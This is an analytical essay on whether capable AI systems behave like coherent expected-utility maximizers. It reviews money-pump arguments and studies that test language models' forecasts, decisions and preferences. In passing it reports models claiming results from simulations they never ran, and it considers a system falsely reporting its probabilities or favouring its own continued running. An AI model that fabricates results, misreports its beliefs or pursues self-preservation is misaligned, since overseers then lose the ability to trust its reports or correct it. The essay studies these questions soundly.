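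Petersen compares the remaining cases to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the direction arbitrarily. This answer works better for someone designing the mule than for someone who first sees it halfway to the hay, because from then on it behaves as if it simply preferred hay. Bales, who is concerned with predicting behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

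A commenter on Thornley's essay asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Markets are a partial example. They are useful, and we can't tell from their prices which large trades they would accept, but a market is a collection of traders rather than a single planner. Thornley seems right that a system can avoid sure losses without complete preferences. Whether a particular system's preferences are complete depends on how its developers trained it.

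### How much capable systems gain by avoiding exploitation

Even if every violation of the axioms could lead to a loss, capable systems might tolerate the risk. Bales finds that one axiom, continuity, has no money pump. Suppose a system considers a blackout so bad that its preferences violate continuity. It may pay $1,000 to remove a 1% risk of a blackout, and the same $1,000 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The system gets a real reduction in risk each time, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, even if the spending looks extravagant.

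Successful institutions also violate the axioms. Bales imagines a three-person company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board has circular preferences even if each member's are consistent. Companies still use majority voting despite competition, which suggests that the losses from circular preferences are small or that voting has advantages that outweigh them.

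Immunity to money pumps has limited benefits. A money pump harms a system only if the necessary trades come up, and an adversary needs to know the system's preferences and control something it wants. Such an adversary could often use fraud or threats instead, which work just as well against a coherent system.

Immunity also takes effort that developers could spend on making the system better at its work, and exact expected-utility maximization takes too much computation in any detailed model of the world. A system with circular preferences may even have a reason not to fix them in its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would then give up resources to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

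Bales concludes that the argument fails as stated but supports the weaker claim that development will probably push advanced systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations that they meet often and where they risk being exploited. How closely their behavior will match that of expected-utility maximizers is uncertain.

### What would supply the premises

AI Impacts similarly describes the pressure towards coherence as only "non-zero", and possibly too weak to matter in many cases. A system can make itself coherent only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Developers could make the change instead, but they would mainly want the system's preferences to match their own.

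The pressure toward expected-utility maximization applies only to systems with preferences that their choices could frustrate. It doesn't apply to a predictor that makes no trade-offs in anything it values, however accurate the predictor becomes. Shah describes an extreme case, a system whose internal predictions of the future are very good but never affect what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that follows from what people choose to build, not from intelligence itself.

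Training corrects a predictor when its forecasts are inaccurate, and a model with limited capacity may have to give up accuracy on some questions to gain it on others. This can lead it to trade accuracy between forecasts at a consistent rate. But trading fuel for blackouts doesn't affect its score, so training doesn't give it a rate for that trade.

A forecaster can look for the missing premises in the way a system was trained and in the way its owner uses it:

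- *Rewards for results.* Levine points out that reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, which gives training an explicit objective. The agent may still learn to pursue something other than the reward.
- *Recurring trade-offs.* The system repeatedly spends money, fuel or time to get other things, so inconsistent rates of exchange waste resources.
- *Correction for total losses.* Someone adds up the results of many decisions and retrains or replaces a system that does badly. Alternatively, the system reviews its own record and can change how it chooses.
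- *Informed adversaries.* Other parties, such as traders in a wholesale power market, can learn how the system chooses and profit from its inconsistencies.

None of these applies if the electricity company's system only forecasts demand and the company scores it only on accuracy. The first three apply if the system also runs the reserve station and the company retrains it every month to reduce the combined cost of starts and shortages. The retraining should push both of its thresholds towards 0.2, because every night the wording changes its decision, the expected cost rises. Retraining would have much less effect on an inconsistency that appears only in an emergency that happens once every ten years.

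## Testing whether a system's forecasts can be beaten

The forecaster at the electricity company can test her system's predictions without knowing anything about its goals. Epistemic efficiency means that an observer cannot predict the direction of the system's errors, so the most direct test is to have someone try to predict it. An easier test is to look for contradictions among the forecasts, which she can do without waiting for the events to happen.

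### Searching for a correction

To test for efficiency, she should:

1. Choose a domain and a rival, such as next-day demand in one region and the company's own engineers. The rival can also be a market price, another model or a simple formula.
2. Collect forecasts on questions that resolve after the system's training data end, and record them before anyone knows the answers.
3. Score the system and the rival on the same questions with a strictly proper score.
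4. Look for a correction to the system's forecasts that the rival could have named in advance.

Suppose that events to which the system gives a probability of 0.8 happen only 70% of the time. Its average Brier penalty on them is 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22. Anyone can lower the penalty to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by subtracting 0.1 from these forecasts, without knowing anything about their subject. In general, changing the forecast to match the frequency reduces the average penalty by the square of the gap between them.

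The rival must name the correction in advance because every record contains patterns that arose by chance. Even if the system's forecasts of 0.8 were exactly right, there would be about a one in five chance that 14 or fewer of 20 such events happened. The chance of 70 or fewer out of 100 is only about 1%, but a rival who checks a hundred groups of that size (Mondays, holidays, cold mornings) should expect to find about one with a count that low. The rival should therefore look for corrections in one part of the record, write them down, and test them on another part.

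An evaluator should test whether combining a system's forecasts with a rival's improves on the system, even if the system beats the rival. Suppose the system's forecasts miss the true chances by 0.1, too high as often as too low, and a rival engineer's miss by 0.15, independently of the system's. These errors add 0.01 to the system's average squared-error penalty and 0.0225 to the engineer's. If the engineer averages the two forecasts, the errors partly cancel and add only about 0.008. The engineer is the worse forecaster but can still improve on the system, so the system is not efficient relative to her.

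### How current systems compare with experts and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. An earlier update from the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

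This means the data don't show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it admits that the statistical extrapolation it uses to cover the period since then grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection seems fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

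Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants are shown a market price for each of these. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The tests appear to use the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is somewhat more accurate than the price entrants were shown, from ten days earlier. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

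Most of these systems are therefore not efficient relative to anyone who can look up a market price, because replacing their forecasts with the price improves them, and anyone could have proposed that in advance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating the market. Both did better than the due-date price on average, and Dominus gives these results some weight because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis.

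Including the market price in a question also makes a good score harder to interpret. On ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 50. The institute's baseline models typically got 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have got about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. A system's score on these questions may mostly reflect the accuracy of the market.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and it chooses the bots by their record on questions the professionals don't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't affect the choice. A team's forecast is roughly the median or average of its members' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

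$$100 \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, so they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the average had risen to −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that it rose further to −0.26, which is too close to zero to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer.

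On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But luck usually plays some part in winning a contest with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition results.

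Winning a tournament, even through skill, doesn't show that a system's forecasts are efficient, because a tournament ranks forecasters by their scores and doesn't give the losers a chance to correct the winner's forecasts. In spring 2026, the Metaculus professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were close because the bots won by larger margins. If the professionals could tell beforehand which questions the bots would get wrong, they could improve on the bots' forecasts despite the near tie.

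Trading profits also don't show whether a system's own forecasts can be beaten. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. If this wasn't luck, the AI could predict errors in those prices, so the market was not efficient relative to the AI. Someone else might still be able to predict the AI's errors.

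### Finding contradictions without outcomes

Checking forecasts for contradictions is faster, because it needs only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events. It relies on a theorem that de Finetti proved in the 1930s. For any finite collection of events, the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if they allow no Dutch book, which is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a profit.

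Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure. Let pᵢ be the system's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the size of the bet on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. A bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in possible outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The *arbitrage profit* is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee when the sizes of the bets add up to at most one dollar:

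$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

To compute this, let t be the profit in the worst outcome. The task is then to make t as large as possible while keeping

$$\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i) \ge t \quad \text{for every outcome } j$$

and the total size of the bets within one dollar. If purchases and sales are separate variables, every condition is linear, and standard software can solve the resulting *linear program* exactly.

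In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecasts a stock's return the next day, measured in standard deviations. It assigns a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but in a separate query the model assigns 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A bettor can buy a third of a share in each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a share in the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011.

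The arbitrage profit also equals the size of the smallest change that would remove every contradiction, where size means the largest amount any single forecast has to move. In the example, raising each narrow forecast by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes them agree. The accuracy theorem implies that an observer who finds a contradiction can always name a correction in advance, even if they cannot forecast stocks.

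The measure covers only the events in the test. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, so zero profit on ten events doesn't guarantee zero profit on twenty. A test can't include everything, because even thirty logically unrelated yes-or-no events have over a billion possible combinations. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking for complete coherence is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

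### How coherent language models' forecasts are

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to 15 language models. They picked two stocks on each of 50 trading days from August to December 2025, for 100 stock-days. Each model received a stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without the stock's name, and had to forecast the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one, and the models forecast each event in a separate session. The researchers collected 365,100 answers across all the variations.

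Every model gave contradictory forecasts. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings).

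The narrow range of Brier scores partly reflects how hard daily returns are to predict. A forecaster who ignored the data and gave each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 every day would have an average Brier score of 0.214 across the fourteen events, whatever happened. The least accurate model did slightly worse than that, and the most accurate did only about 0.018 better. Accuracy and coherence went together across these models, but the forecaster who ignored the data would be perfectly coherent with almost the worst accuracy in the study.

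More complex questions produced more contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and added questions about both together, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024 on average. This matters for forecasts about power stations because the risk of a shortage depends on combinations of events, such as a large station failing on a cold evening.

Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note to the question, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions, and the worst increased them about tenfold. The two with the largest effect were a non-expert's guess that the probability was around 70% and a remark that the person asking felt optimistic. Some additions that looked useful also increased contradictions, including a news headline about the company and instructions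 for making the forecast.

Asking for all fourteen forecasts in one query almost eliminated the contradictions. Repeating a question and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts. The contradictions therefore came mainly from asking related questions separately rather than from random variation.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern in questions about politics, economics and other events. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, a bettor could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the sets for almost every model and type of contradiction. When a model answered the related questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. A system that starts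 a new session for every question is therefore likely to contradict itself more often than one that has access to its earlier answers.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update on evidence by conditionalizing. They invented a world with eight classes of protein and six laboratory tests, and gave the models all the relevant probabilities. Without a reasoning step, the models gave the correct class a final probability that was on average at least 0.3 lower than an ideal calculator's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched the ideal once it could run code, while models without code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run.

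Daniel Paleka and colleagues had earlier checked language models for particular kinds of contradiction in *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (2025). According to Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka's team also found that more coherent models tend to be more accurate. This correlation makes the check a useful early warning before outcomes are known. But because the correlation is across different models, it doesn't show that removing one model's contradictions would make its forecasts good.

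### What can mislead the tester

A system whose training data includes the outcomes can pass both tests. Andrews and Sarkar tested models on dates after GPT-OSS-120B's release, but several of the other models had training data from after the test period began, so their Brier scores may be too favourable. Leaked outcomes can also hide contradictions in a model's forecasts, because a model that had memorized the returns would give every event a probability of 0 or 1 and be perfectly coherent. The safest precaution is to use only forecasts that the system made before the event.

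Overconfidence can hide contradictions too. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model had almost no measurable incoherence, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers. Scoring the forecasts against outcomes would reveal the overconfidence.

The format of a question can change the forecast even if the model predicts text perfectly. Dragonevskiy imagines training text written in equal amounts by two people, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose that the first wrote 70% of the formal text and the second wrote 70% of the casual text. A perfect text predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. Both numbers predict the text accurately, but they contradict each other as answers about the world, and a bettor could gain 40 cents by buying one share at 30 cents and selling one at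 70. More training data would not remove the difference. The forecaster should therefore ask each question in several formats, including the one the company will use.

Good results in one domain may also not carry over to another. In the spring 2026 tournament, the Metaculus bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions but worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although the samples were small. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought they were weaker than top superforecasters on such questions. An electricity company often needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a shortage would be if it left the reserve station off. If it always starts the station when the forecast is high, it will have few outcomes to check those forecasts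 against.

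## Testing whether its choices follow from its forecasts

A system can forecast well and still make choices that don't follow from its forecasts. The electricity company's system might put the chance of record demand at 0.3 but leave the reserve station off, even though the costs favour starting it whenever that chance is above 0.2. The forecaster can test for this by stating the costs and asking questions whose right answers depend only on those costs and the system's own probability.

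### One decision at a time

The test has four steps:

1. Give the system the evidence and ask only for the probability of the event. Repeat this in several separate sessions and average the answers.
2. In a fresh session, give the same evidence, state what each kind of mistake would cost, and ask for a choice together with a probability.
3. Compare the two probabilities to see whether mentioning the costs moved the belief.
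4. Check whether the choice has the lowest expected cost at the probability reported with it.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to small open language models. In one case, a 27-year-old student has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses over two semesters. The penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for missing a dropout, so a model should intervene if its forecast probability of dropout is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.091.

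Suppose a model that sees only the evidence gives a probability of 0.6. If it gives 0.6 again in the second session but doesn't intervene, it has misapplied the costs. If it gives 0.05 and doesn't intervene, its choice fits its reported probability, but the costs have changed its belief, even though the expense of missing a dropout doesn't make the student less likely to drop out. If it gives 0.3 and intervenes, it has made the right choice, so a tester who looked only at choices would not notice that the belief had halved.

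Yamin and colleagues drew ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects ranging from loan defaults to machine failures. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which set thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and described each decision in eight ways, such as an insurance purchase or a bet with a bookmaker. Asking everything twice gave 16,000 decision prompts. The six models came from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and had 2 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

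The models answer with some randomness, so the two probabilities would differ slightly even if the costs had no effect. The researchers estimated this noise by repeating prompts, and defined the excess shift in belief as

$$\text{excess} = \sqrt{\max(\text{average shift}^2 - \text{noise}^2,\ 0)}$$

An average shift of 0.20 with noise of 0.08, for example, leaves an excess of about 0.18.

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of each model's choices contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer. Choosing by coin toss would contradict it half the time. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. The excess shift in belief was between 0.16 and 0.24, enough to move a probability across most of the test's thresholds even if it started fairly far from them.

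Reasoning before answering made the choices of the more capable models much more consistent. With reasoning, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves on only 5% to 8% of prompts, while the smaller models did so on 15% to 50%. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly reports that its measure of the mismatch between a model's action and its estimated beliefs and preferences fell by roughly 40% after reasoning. But reasoning did not reliably keep beliefs steady in Yamin and colleagues' test, where the excess shift still ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

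The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples that paired the model's original probability with the choice that minimized expected cost at that probability. They never used the actual outcomes as training targets, so the training could make a model's choices fit its forecasts without teaching it to forecast better.

Models trained to give an immediate answer contradicted themselves less often in every group of test prompts, and their excess shift in belief fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. On subjects not covered in training, their choices fit their stated probabilities about as well as on familiar ones, but the excess shift in belief was two to three times as large. New descriptions of the decision barely affected the shift in belief but made the choices worse. When training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as all bets and trades, these models still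 erred on 16% to 43% of the prompts in that class.

Models trained to write out the calculation did best on familiar descriptions, where Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs less than 2% of the time. On unfamiliar classes, three of the six did worse than they had when reasoning without training. These models had learned how to do the calculation better than when to use it in a new situation. An electricity company that fine-tunes a system on one style of request should therefore test it on others.

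### When the tester doesn't know the costs

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test a system's stated probabilities without assuming anything about how the system weighs different mistakes. If a stated probability sums up everything the system knows about an event, the system's choice should carry no further information about whether the event will happen.

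Suppose the system reports a 0.3 chance of record demand on 100 days and starts the reserve station on 50 of them. Record demand arrives on 20 of those 50 days and on 10 of the other 50. The forecast is right on average, but record demand is twice as common on the days the system starts the station, so the system was using information that it left out of its forecast.

Yamin and colleagues tried this on four medical diagnosis tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict statistical test, but the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing a model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama.

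They also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, and found a clear violation in only one of the 16 combinations. A system that passes both checks behaves as some roughly rational chooser with the stated belief would. It may not hold that belief, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its probabilities and make choices that fit the false reports.

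### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether an observer who infers a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers can predict the rest. They put 16 prompts to nine language models about each of 500 cases in three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a player in Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, is a werewolf;
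- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment will produce the higher average result.

Three of the prompts are questions about how likely the event is, to be answered with a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other thirteen require a decision. One of these is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. Each of the other twelve includes a probability threshold, the relative severity of mistakes, or the terms of a bet, with numbers chosen so that the same action is right in all three versions.

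Smolin and Wilder treat the belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. Each answer depends on z with some randomness. For a decision prompt j, the chance of choosing to act satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The model has a 50% chance of acting when the right-hand side is zero, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. For example, with β equal to 2 and a tipping point of 0.2, a model acts 94% of the time if its belief is 0.5 and 4% of the time if its belief is 0.05. Under this formula, a model can be erratic, but a higher belief always makes it more likely to act.

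The researchers estimated α and β on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and their scores fell roughly in line with their general ability.

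A harder version of the test left out one type of decision prompt and one whole domain when fitting the formula. Predictions for the strongest models were still accurate, so their behaviour followed a pattern that carried over from kidney patients to party games. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

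The weaker models' choices depended on the form of a question as well as its content. These models often had to be more confident to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the researchers examined in detail.

The belief also depended partly on the session. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In the four-step test, using a fresh session prevents the first answer from influencing the second, but the model may reason its way to a different belief in the new session even if the costs don't affect its belief. Averaging over several sessions reduces this problem.

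### Predictable choices and incoherent odds

Every language model in Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock returns gave odds that a bettor could exploit. A single belief could still predict much of a model's behaviour, because a betting test counts any inconsistency, however small, while Smolin and Wilder measure how well one answer predicts another, allowing for noise and for differences in scale between prompts.

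Suppose a system gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for record demand on three days. When asked separately about the chance of no record, it gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Each pair adds up to 1.1, so a bettor can sell the system one share in each outcome for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1. The system therefore fails the betting test every day, but its second answer can be predicted perfectly from its first, and its concordance is 1.

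Another difference is that Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts all concern one event, whereas the stock study compared forecasts of different but logically related events. A model could respond consistently with its belief about each event even if those beliefs contradict one another. Yamin and colleagues found some evidence of this in their medical tasks. They asked models for the probability of a disease, then for its probability given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and checked whether the conditional probabilities averaged out to the first one. They report that models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this test.

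Which standard matters depends on the forecaster's purpose. If she wants to predict when the system will start the reserve station, she only needs a noisy but steady relation between its beliefs and its actions. But if the system posts prices in a wholesale market, a contradiction of a few percentage points could cost the company money every day.

### Consistency in spending and in bets

A system with its own budget faces choices whose costs nobody has stated. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing such systems with theorems from economics that apply to a finite list of choices. The tester doesn't need a record of outcomes or a view about what the system should prefer.

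Sydney Afriat proved one of these theorems, about spending, in 1967. Suppose a system has $10,000 a month for maintenance visits and fuel deliveries. In January a visit costs $2,000 and a delivery $1,000, and the system buys four visits and two deliveries. In February the prices are reversed, and it buys two visits and four deliveries. It could have bought February's combination in January for $8,000, so its January choice implies that it prefers four visits and two deliveries. By the same reasoning, its February choice implies the opposite. If the system always wants more visits or more deliveries, no stable set of preferences fits both choices.

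Afriat's test detects such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of several choices. Economists call the condition the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. Choices satisfy it exactly when they all maximize the same utility function, in which more is always better, within their budgets. A common measure of how close choices come to satisfying it is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied, when comparing purchases, without leaving any contradictions. This fraction is 0.8 in the example and 1 for perfectly consistent choices.

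According to Andrews, a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert substantially reduced its consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, model version and subject, and that the theory assumes a single agent. Andrews proposes fixing one role for each batch of questions, but a company would then learn about consistency only within that role.

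In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a test of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money could together explain all of a system's bets. The utility function must be *concave*, meaning that an extra dollar is never worth more to the system when it is richer.

Suppose the company's system can buy two kinds of contract, one that pays $6 if the winter is cold and one that pays $6 if it is mild. At first, cold contracts cost $4 and mild ones $2, and the system spends $60 on twelve cold contracts and six mild ones. Since it chose a larger payout for a cold winter despite the higher price, it must give a cold winter a probability of at least 4/6, or two thirds. Later, with no new information, both contracts cost $3 and the system has $120. It buys 16 cold contracts and 24 mild ones, which makes sense only if its probability for a cold winter is at most one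 half.

These purchases pass Afriat's test because the system could not have afforded the second set when it bought the first, but they fail the joint test because no single probability fits both sets. Echenique and Saito's general condition extends this comparison to any number of bets and possible outcomes, and standard software can check whether the condition holds. Andrews had found no published use of the condition on language models by August 2026.

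Each theorem gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so if a system passes, its answers are fully consistent with the relevant kind of rationality. But it could still fail on the next question, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that preferences inferred from one class of risky choices need not describe behaviour outside it. Passing also doesn't mean that the system's beliefs are accurate or its preferences sensible.

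A system can also fail the basic joint test for a good reason. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever the weather, but an electricity company needs money more in a cold winter, when emergency power is expensive. A system buying contracts on the company's behalf might fail for that reason alone. Andrews points out that Echenique and Saito also provide a version of the test that lets the value of money vary with circumstances.

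### Whose costs the choices serve

A language model may not fully adopt the costs a user states. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the costs that would best explain models' medical decisions, including decisions to defer instead of giving a diagnosis. They then told the models to use particular costs. The inferred costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but often fell short or went too far. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.

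The costs that the models gave as the basis for their decisions matched only 24% to 60% of what they did. Adding a model's own earlier probability to the prompt substantially changed the costs inferred from its decisions and made it less inclined to defer. If those costs came from a fixed set of values inside the model, repeating a number the model itself had supplied should not change them.

Even if a system used the stated costs perfectly, that would reveal little about what it wants. In the October study of small models, the same student's case comes with a threshold of 0.091 in one prompt and 0.909 in another. A model that answers both correctly is applying different values each time, both supplied by the researchers. If it had firm values of its own about students dropping out, its answers would tend to depart from one threshold or the other.

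Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the prompts. A model could still give a probability, but the prompt no longer determined the right action. Without fine-tuning or reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, on only 11% to 43% of prompts. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. After fine-tuning to answer immediately, five of the six models scored at least 93%. Fine-tuning had thus taught those five to recognize when they needed somebody else's values before they could choose.

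A short program could pass all of these tests by reading the two costs, computing the threshold and comparing it with a forecast. The program would serve any user's goals without having any of its own, so if a language model passes them too, that is evidence that it can serve goals but not that it has its own.

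## Testing whether it pursues stable ends

A system that can apply anyone's costs may also have preferences of its own. To find out, a tester has to make it choose without telling it what matters, then check whether it shows the same preferences when the wording changes, when it has work to do, and both early and late in a long task. The forecaster at the electricity company needs to know this if her system will ever receive incomplete instructions. If it always favours keeping itself running, for example, she can expect that preference to affect how it fills the gaps. She can predict very little from preferences that change with the phrasing of the question.

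### Fitting one ranking to many choices

*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, describes a large search for such preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders to estimate the probability that a model prefers one outcome to the other.

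They then assigned each outcome a utility that varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². If the variation follows a normal curve, the choice between x and y depends on the gap between their means, measured against the combined spread of the two utilities:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Suppose the model's utilities for outcomes x and y vary independently and are normally distributed. Let d be the difference between their means, x minus y, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. The probability that the model prefers x is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below d. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, d is 1, so the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If a model's choices all come from one noisy ranking, utilities fitted to some of the choices should predict the rest.

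By this standard, more capable models were more consistent. They had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. More capable models also placed a value on each gamble that was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

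Arbitrary answers seem unlikely to produce these numbers. But a model could also produce them by predicting what a typical writer or AI assistant would say, because such a character has a fairly consistent ranking too. The researchers found that capable models have similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is why.

Another of their results suggests that a consistent ranking may change over time. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a sum A after t months is worth A/(1 + kt) today. A chooser with k = 1 values $1,500 next month at $750, so it takes $1,000 now. Offered $1,000 in 12 months or $1,500 in 13, it values them at about $77 and $107, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. After 12 months, it will want to switch to the $1,000. The researchers only compared immediate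 sums with delayed ones, so this reversal is a prediction from the shape of the curve, not an observation.

The researchers checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request and relabelled the options. They also placed the questions after long records of software engineering work. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that irrelevant text doesn't greatly change the survey answers. But the models were still only answering survey questions, and the software work gave them no chance to bring about an outcome they preferred.

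### Allowing the model not to choose

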